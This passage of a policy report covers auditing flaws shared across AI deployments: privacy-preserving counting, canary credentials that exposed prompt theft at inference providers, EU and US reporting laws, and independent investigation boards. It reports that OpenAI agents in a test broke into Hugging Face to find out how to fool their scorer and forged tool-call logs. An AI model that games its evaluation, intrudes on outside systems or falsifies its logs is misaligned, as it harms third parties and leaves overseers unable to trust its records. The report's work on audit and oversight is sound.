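The random numbers cancel out in the total. With real counts, the companies would use much larger random numbers. An auditor who asks several overlapping questions can still learn something about one person from the totals, so the companies may also add random noise. If each of 400 companies adds a typical amount of noise to its own count, the total is off by up to about 55 either way, a large error if the true total is 155. If they add that amount only once, to the total, it is off by about 3.

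Google has used secure aggregation to combine data from the keyboards of many phones. Aggregating a single number takes little computation. An auditor can use the total to see how big the problem is, but not which companies were affected. Each company knows its own count and must then warn its own users.

To match records between companies, the auditor can use *private set intersection*, which finds the items that two lists have in common without disclosing the rest. Suppose the replies hospital A received contained a stranger's text, including 40 patient numbers, and hospital B wants to know whether any of those numbers are its own. Both hospitals apply the same hash function H, which turns a patient number into an element of a large mathematical group. Each hospital also has a secret exponent, *a* for A and *b* for B.

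1. B sends H(y)ᵇ for each of its patients *y*.
2. A raises each value to the power *a* and returns them in the same order.
3. A sends H(x)ᵃ for each of the 40 leaked numbers *x*.
4. B raises these to the power *b* and looks for matches, because H(x)ᵃᵇ equals H(y)ᵃᵇ only if *x* and *y* are the same number.

B learns which of its patients' numbers leaked, and A learns only how many patients B has. For 500,000 patients, the calculation takes a minute or two on one processor core, and each transfer of B's list is about 16 megabytes. Related methods let web browsers check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones. B could cheat by adding celebrities to its list to find out whether their data leaked, so an auditor may need to approve the list first.

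Private set intersection only finds exact matches. If a model paraphrased a patient's history, the hospitals would have to compare full texts. They could send encrypted copies to a TEE running only an agreed search program, which would return matches and delete everything else. Cloud companies already rent out "clean rooms" for this kind of work, mostly with advertising and medical data. However, this would put all the logs in one place, protected by hardware with the weakness that *TEE.fail* exploited. It would be safer to upload only suspicious replies and the prompts from the same few minutes.

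### Decoys in the prompt

Every tool so far relies on records that a provider or deployer creates. Outsiders can create their own evidence with *canary credentials*, which are passwords or keys with no legitimate use. Anyone who tries one must have got it from where its owner planted it.

Moore (2026), chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports the largest study of this kind in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, and each prompt contained its own web addresses and credentials. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the credentials included genuine Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys for empty accounts with full logging. Dragos could therefore trace each use to one prompt and to the model, privacy setting and router (a service that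 passes requests to whichever provider is available).

The team also mapped the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and when it did so. Dragos also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger error messages, because each router wraps the error message from the next router in its own. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred passed through a system that Dragos could not identify. A deployer on one of these routes could not list every company to ask for logs.

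Attackers had broken into three providers, the first by mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, some of them in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, in which case the provider's own activity log might have looked normal.

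At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero data retention. That setting controls what the provider stores, so it does not stop an intruder from copying requests in transit.

The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create users of their own. Keys that Dragos had sent to two different providers turned up almost at once on a single rented server. This suggests that one attacker was inside both providers, which neither could have discovered from its own records.

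Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, some sellers had switched on logging and were reading the prompts they received. One person in France tried to log in to a server as its administrator by typing in passwords from two prompts by hand. An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. One address appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the address, so somebody must have kept the full text.

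On 22 November OpenRouter, a large router, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Constantin (2026) notes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that OpenRouter cut some of these only as a precaution. Neither company has named the three providers on its list or confirmed that the lists match. Miller reports that OpenRouter's three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method for continuous testing, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

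How much a canary proves depends on what happens to it. An innocent explanation is hard to find when someone logs in with a stolen key and tries to create new users, but a visit to a web address is more ambiguous. The Chinese version of the same article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports a statement by the AI company MiniMax that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and automatically visited some of those addresses. MiniMax found no disclosure to outsiders beyond the visits in the requests it checked. Whatever the motive, the visits still prove that its system processed and stored part of those prompts.

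Canaries can also help to date a theft. If an auditor knows when each key went out, the first and last stolen keys give the minimum period of the thief's access. The time of use is a less reliable guide because the delay before use varies. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who took 53 canary AWS keys from decoy servers over six days and tried each on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. Cornelißen, however, reports that one large US provider fetched a planted address again more than two months after the only request that contained it. The auditor should therefore keep watching canaries for months.

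If a thief copies a share *q* of all requests and tries a share *u* of the keys in them, the probability that at least one of *n* canaries reacts is

1 − (1 − q·u)ⁿ.

A thief who copies 1% of requests and tries a tenth of the keys in them would set off at least one of 3,000 canary keys about 95% of the time, but a thief who wants medical histories and ignores keys would set off none. Careful thieves can also recognise decoy keys, because an AWS key encodes its account number and some decoy accounts are well known.

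Sending two million 500-token prompts to plant canaries costs $1,000 at $1 per million tokens, and someone has to watch the accounts. Providers don't need to cooperate, but readers have to trust whoever planted the canaries. A researcher could reduce that dependence by entering a hash of the full list in a witnessed log before sending anything. Even then, a canary shows only that someone read the prompt containing it. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also took real customers' requests, but its data cannot identify them.

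### The Cloudflare leak again

In the Cloudflare leak, 155 overlong prompts got replies based on other customers' leftover text. The leak is a useful test case for these tools because its cause and size are known.

| Tool | What it would have added | What it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed weights | Nothing, because the right model was running | The leak |
| Signed receipt | Dated proof of the faulty configuration; a token count of 1 for a prompt of 700,000 | Whose text leaked |
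| TEE | A public list of machines with the flawed SGLang version | The leak, which would have happened inside the protected machine |
| Token margins or TOPLOC | Evidence that a reply did not follow from its prompt | Every reply that nobody checked |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A missing proof for each bad reply | In practice everything, since prompts this long are far beyond the prototypes |
| Query sent to the data | A count from every other company that runs SGLang | Companies that did not log prompt lengths |
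| Canary credentials | Very little | Recipients who never tried a stranger's key |

The receipt would have helped only if it included a token count made by the machine that ran the model. SGLang's one-token placeholder would have made that count very different from the customer's own, so the customer's software could have rejected the first bad reply. A count or hash made when the request arrived would have looked normal.

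Token margins could have exposed the fault even if no one suspected it. If Cloudflare had checked a random 1% of replies, it would have had a 79% chance of including at least one of the 155 faulty ones. The margins on those replies would have been enormous because the model had generated them without processing the prompt. The check would have had to run on machines with enough cache for the whole prompt, since a second copy of the faulty setup might have failed in the same way. Because GLM-5.3 is an open model, a well-equipped customer who had saved the prompt, reply and seed could have run the check without Cloudflare's help.

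A harmless variant of the canary would have taken even less effort. A tester could have put an invented code word at the start of a 700,000-token prompt and asked the model to repeat it. The model never received the prompt, so it would almost certainly have failed the first time.

Sending a query to other operators, each with its own length threshold, is the only step that would still be worthwhile. Nobody seems to have organised this, and operators that delete their logs after 30 days have probably lost most of the evidence.

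None of these tools would have identified the customers whose text leaked. Identifying them would require the serving software to record which request last filled each page of cache memory, but this would take little space. Cloudflare's cache had about 10,600 pages of 64 tokens each, so storing the current 8-byte request number for every page would take 85 kilobytes. Keeping a history would mean logging about 160 page numbers for every 10,000-token prompt, or roughly 600 bytes, compared with 40 kilobytes for the text itself. The request numbers could also prevent such leaks if the software blocked each request from reading pages filled by another, except where requests deliberately share the same opening text.

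## Who must keep records, report flaws and let auditors in

Recording which request last filled each page of memory would cost Cloudflare very little, but it would mainly help the people whose text leaked, who have no say in how Cloudflare builds its service. For much of the evidence an audit needs, one party likewise pays to keep it and others benefit. Laws and contracts can change that. By December 2026, several laws required, or would soon require, some AI companies to keep logs or report incidents. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with serious harm from one system in mind, so they are a poor fit for a modest flaw in 400 systems.

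### Legal duties as of December 2026

| Law and start date | Whom it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Flaw shared by many deployers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 (2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | None; the duty is continuous | Keep logs for at least six months and the provider's documentation for ten years | Covered only where the deployments are high-risk |
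| EU AI Act, Article 73 (formally 2 August 2026) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Partly covered, as a "widespread infringement" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Covered product by product |
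| California's SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Covered only if the harm is extreme |
| New York's RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Covered only if the harm is extreme |

The AI Act's duties depend on whether a system is *high-risk*. High-risk systems include AI that ranks job applicants, scores people's credit or helps decide who gets public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift. A hospital's assistant for drafting discharge letters may well fall outside the category.

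Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. For other systems the provider decides what is relevant, so a log that omits the full assembled input might still comply. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The flaw in Anthropic's contractor filters lasted eleven months, so logs kept for the minimum time would cover just over half of a similar flaw's duration, even if somebody found it on its last day. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes to the system, which could help an auditor work out when a flaw was introduced.

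None of these four articles applies yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the articles' new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Most systems already in use by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design.

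Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, on incident reports, is in the ninth chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules the EU postponed include those that define "high-risk", so probably no one has to file such a report before December 2027.

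Once Article 73 takes effect, a provider whose system is involved in an incident will have to notify the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This unusual requirement will help auditors because an authority could ask for a copy of the faulty version. The provider could still repair the fault quickly after giving notice.

The Act's closest concept to a shared flaw is "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries. It shortens the reporting deadline to two days. A flaw that affected 400 deployers in a single country would not qualify. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, already in force, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty covers faults in a widely used model, whatever the deployers do with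 it, but not faults in serving software that another organisation wrote.

The Cyber Resilience Act suits shared software better. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, who would include deployers.

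If 50 products contain the same exploited component, each manufacturer that learns of it must report it, so the authorities may be able to see the pattern. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers need not search their older products for flaws, and that reporting is not retroactive. The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, whether from its own tests, a customer's complaint or a news story. The duty does not cover most stand-alone cloud services or volunteers who publish free software without selling it, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product must report.

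SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to *frontier developers*, which train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

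A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A flaw that leaks patients' records at 90 hospitals would fall far below these thresholds.

When a report is due, it need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. It does not have to list deployments or give an exposure window. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators may receive copies with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary.

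New York's law requires the same four items but within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor's memorandum on the bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), states that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of what it knows. This is realistic, since a developer often cannot see what happened to a derived model, but it does not oblige the company that modified the model to supply the missing facts. New York's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so it might ask for those facts later.

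### Testing the laws on the hospital leak

In the example of the leak between sessions, a provider's faulty update reached 250 deployments and affected 90. Suppose all of them were in the EU and the leak was discovered today. The AI Act's logging rules would not yet apply. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply only if the provider sold the serving software as a product, so a provider that ran everything on its own servers would probably be exempt. Under that act, a leak might count as a severe incident even without an attacker. The two American laws would not apply, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion.

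The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law about personal data, would matter most. A provider that processes personal data for a hospital must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. The hospital then generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and must tell patients directly if the risk to them is high. Of the laws covered here, only the GDPR requires the provider to tell the deployer about a flaw and the deployer to tell the people affected.

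But it works only for personal data, and only once somebody knows of a breach. The other 160 exposed deployments have no known breach, so the provider could stay silent about them. If the provider's list of 90 came from an incomplete search, some of those 160 would have leaked data, and the organisations running them would have no reason to look. A chatbot that gives wrong advice about housing benefit, or an agent that deletes old drafts, may involve no data breach.

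Every reporting duty in the table applies only after somebody has noticed a harm or an attack, but an auditor of a shared flaw usually has to search before anyone knows whether there was harm. It would be more useful for the duty to begin when somebody discovers that a flaw could have taken effect in many deployments. The duty could be limited to telling each exposed deployer the affected versions, the dates and the condition that triggers the flaw, and asking it to keep its logs. With a threshold of, for example, 50 deployers, companies would not have to send notices about every minor bug.

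### From the finder to the people affected

A shared flaw may come to light through an outside researcher, a deployer or a member of the public. Whoever finds it usually knows one example and has no idea how many other systems have the same problem. For an audit to succeed, the news should travel in roughly this order:

1. The finder sends the provider a reproducible example, with the time and the model version.
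2. The provider confirms it, preserves the faulty version and tells whoever maintains the shared component.
3. The provider and the maintainer tell every deployer they can identify to stop deleting logs.
4. Once a repair or workaround exists, deployers receive the exact trigger condition and a query to run on their records.
5. Deployers report their counts to the auditor and contact the people affected.

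The third step should not wait for the fourth, because evidence is lost in the meantime. A request to preserve logs reveals almost nothing, unlike a public description of the flaw, which security researchers often withhold until a repair is ready because it could help attackers. Cloudflare published its account about seven weeks after the repair. By then, a customer that kept logs for 30 days would have had none left from the leak.

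A central register of unrepaired flaws is dangerous too. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the EU's new reporting platform as an extraordinary target for attackers. Additional rules let the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries. The delay helps keep the flaw secret, but deployers elsewhere learn of it later. They could be sent a preservation notice in the meantime.

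In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. They observed that AI lagged far behind software security, where companies invite outsiders to look for bugs and promise not to sue them. Researchers who find a flaw in an AI model may fear that their testing broke the company's terms of use. They also often tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect other companies' models.

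The proposal has three parts. Researchers would file standard reports with fields such as the system version, the time, a description of the flaw, its severity and the people likely to be affected, and would include what others need to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security holes, with legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. A *disclosure coordination centre* would pass each report to every developer, deployer or other organisation the flaw might concern.

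The third part matters most for a shared flaw. Oligo Security did the comparing and tracing itself when it followed ShadowMQ through six serving programs. Most people who find flaws have neither the time nor the incentive to do this. A centre could send the unsafe pattern to every maintainer of serving software at once, as CERT/CC already does for many ordinary vulnerabilities.

Reports of flaws in what models have learned are harder to send to the right developers. If a phrase makes one model ignore its safety training, the centre can't look up which other models share the weakness, but it could ask each developer to test the phrase and reply within, say, a week. Developers would then learn about one another's weaknesses, and some might prefer not to answer. The centre would also need people to weed out duplicates and trivial complaints so that serious reports don't get lost. Both problems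 seem manageable, since the other companies would only have to run a few tests when a flaw turns out to affect just one.

### One testing vendor, several labs

All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says the prompts did not define which systems were in scope. Reports have linked one testing vendor to incidents at several labs. If the reports are right, a mistake in the vendor's setup was a shared flaw, and each lab's exercises were the deployments exposed to it.

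When a vendor's flaw affects several labs, each lab can search its own transcripts, but only the vendor has the client list and its configuration history. A vendor that reviewed its settings on the day Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents could have told every other client which exercises had an open connection and since when. Without that information, a client would not know whether its exercises had the same problem, and might trust a prompt that described them as isolated.

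None of the laws in the table clearly requires the vendor to do this. The vendor doesn't train frontier models or deploy a high-risk system, and the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The incidents also don't appear to meet SB 53's definition, because they caused no known deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them.

Contracts are a quicker remedy than legislation. A lab could require its vendor to report any misconfiguration to all clients within a day or two and to keep dated copies of every test environment. The confidentiality clause would need an exception, because otherwise the vendor might have to hide one client's incident from the others. The vendor can describe the open connection without naming the lab that found it. Anthropic now sets conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber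 safeguards.

Anthropic notified every outside party it knew was affected. Those parties could hardly have worked out the cause on their own, because a company's server logs may record a break-in and the address it came from, but not that the intruder was an AI model attempting an exercise.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the program that scored them worked, so that they could fool it.

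No single organisation had a complete record of what happened. Hugging Face had its own server records, including when it cut off the intruders. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and a dump of the package store that the agents had used as a message board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they reconstructed OpenAI's part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would tend to miss agents that had used the message board for other purposes. On their third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had interacted with the main message board.

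To check how complete their dataset was, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the dataset held a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. This is a good example of testing one record against another, although both records came from OpenAI. Hugging Face provided an independent check when it reported cutting off access on 13 July, which is when the transcripts show the agents losing access.

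The records had weaknesses that an auditor of AI agents should expect to meet again:

- **Times:** the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them, and used 20 exact times from OpenAI to check the method.
- **Deletion:** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.
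- **Forgery:** in about 7% of transcripts, agents had successfully faked a tool call, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. Every case they found was a small experiment.
- **Missing parts:** most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because resetting an agent's container erased its recent history.

The third weakness is that the system being logged wrote false entries as it ran. This is new compared with ordinary computer forensics, where the investigator worries about an intruder who edits the log.

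Safety filters were another obstacle. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack data, presumably because the text of a real attack looks much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. Wijk and colleagues also ran into OpenAI's filters, until OpenAI gave them access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these restrictions. They call this access crucial to their work. A deployer investigating its own break-in may not get such access in time, so it would be sensible to arrange approval with a provider in advance or have an open-weight model ready on its own machines.

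The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. A second reviewer from another company would therefore have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the data outside the company.

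### The access METR had, and the access it was promised

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

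Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. They could not query the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine. These left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work. They report that no important redactions went unexplained.

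The investigators praise OpenAI for inviting them early and sharing so much. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel some of this pressure.

Anthropic promised METR more access for its own four incidents than OpenAI gave. The agreement covers eight weeks, with extensions by mutual consent, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It also includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can examine whether the four cases are part of a pattern, which was out of scope at OpenAI.

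Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a separate arrangement, begun in October 2026, that gives "employee-like access" to a METR team that assesses the company's risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. The terms have changed since an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it made no redactions.

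A company that loses its veto can still keep the evidence private. In November METR published its first big assessment under the new approach, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions intact. A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about this. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to hand over the unredacted report because the information could help competitors. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

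The terms of that assessment would cause problems in an incident investigation. A deployer needs versions, dates and trigger conditions to tell whether it was exposed. If a provider could redact those as trade secrets, the auditor's published conclusion might be useless to the people who have to search their logs.

### An independent investigation board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes in the United States and can compel companies to produce evidence, so the airline does not choose who investigates or what they may see. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the OpenAI investigation posted on the forum LessWrong, called for the same arrangement in AI. The commenter blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and suggested that legislation should require NTSB-style access for incidents above a set severity if companies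 won't grant it voluntarily.

The case for a board that can order companies to preserve evidence is stronger for a shared flaw than for a failure at one company. METR could learn a great deal at OpenAI because most of the evidence was there. When the flaw is in serving software, the evidence may be spread across a maintainer, several providers and 400 deployers, and an auditor invited in by one of them would still need the others' permission to see their records. A board could order all of them on the same day to stop deleting logs.

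The United States tried something similar for software with the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022. The board first investigated a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of products. It found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it also found no authoritative source on exploitation, because many organisations did not collect the information and reporting was largely voluntary. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, during another investigation. An AI board would need legal powers and some protection from sudden closure.

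Confidentiality is a serious objection. Transcripts can contain customers' secrets as well as the company's, and a board that held copies from every large lab would attract spies. Some protections already exist. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, with codenames for unreleased models at the most restricted end. The NTSB may not publish cockpit recordings, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could similarly inspect all the records at the company's premises, take away only what it needed, and publish the trigger condition, the affected versions and the counts. Those details would probably not help a competitor much.

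Companies also worry that what they tell a board will be used against them in a lawsuit. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident from suits for damages, but lets courts use its factual reports. This is a reasonable compromise for AI too. Many victims would have no case without some evidence from the investigation, because the provider holds the records. But letting them use all of it would lead engineers to say as little as possible. People who supply information should also be protected from retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not give outside evaluators this protection.

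The cost seems bearable. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, so 20 investigations of that size would cost $8 million in computing, plus salaries. The NTSB, by comparison, spends roughly $140 million a year. OpenAI provided those credits for free, but a regulator funded by a levy on large developers would not have to depend on the company under investigation. The cost to deployers may be larger. During the Log4j response, one US government department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. A board should therefore send small deployers a ready-made query instead of demanding all their logs.

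Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The science of loss-of-control risk is young and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could check, so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. That is a good reason not to let a board certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to investigating past events, because many of the questions there are ordinary, such as which version ran on which machine. Cotra's argument for openness still applies to the causes of misbehaviour, on which Anthropic changed its view within two months.

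A trigger based only on the severity of a single incident, like the one in SB 53, would miss most shared flaws. A board could instead open a case when a flaw has reached more than a certain number of deployers, or when affected people cannot find out from their own records that they were affected. The Cloudflare leak would meet the second condition with only 155 bad replies. In a short first stage, the board would secure the evidence, confirm the exposure window and send out the query. Most cases could end there, and the board would fully investigate only the few with high counts.
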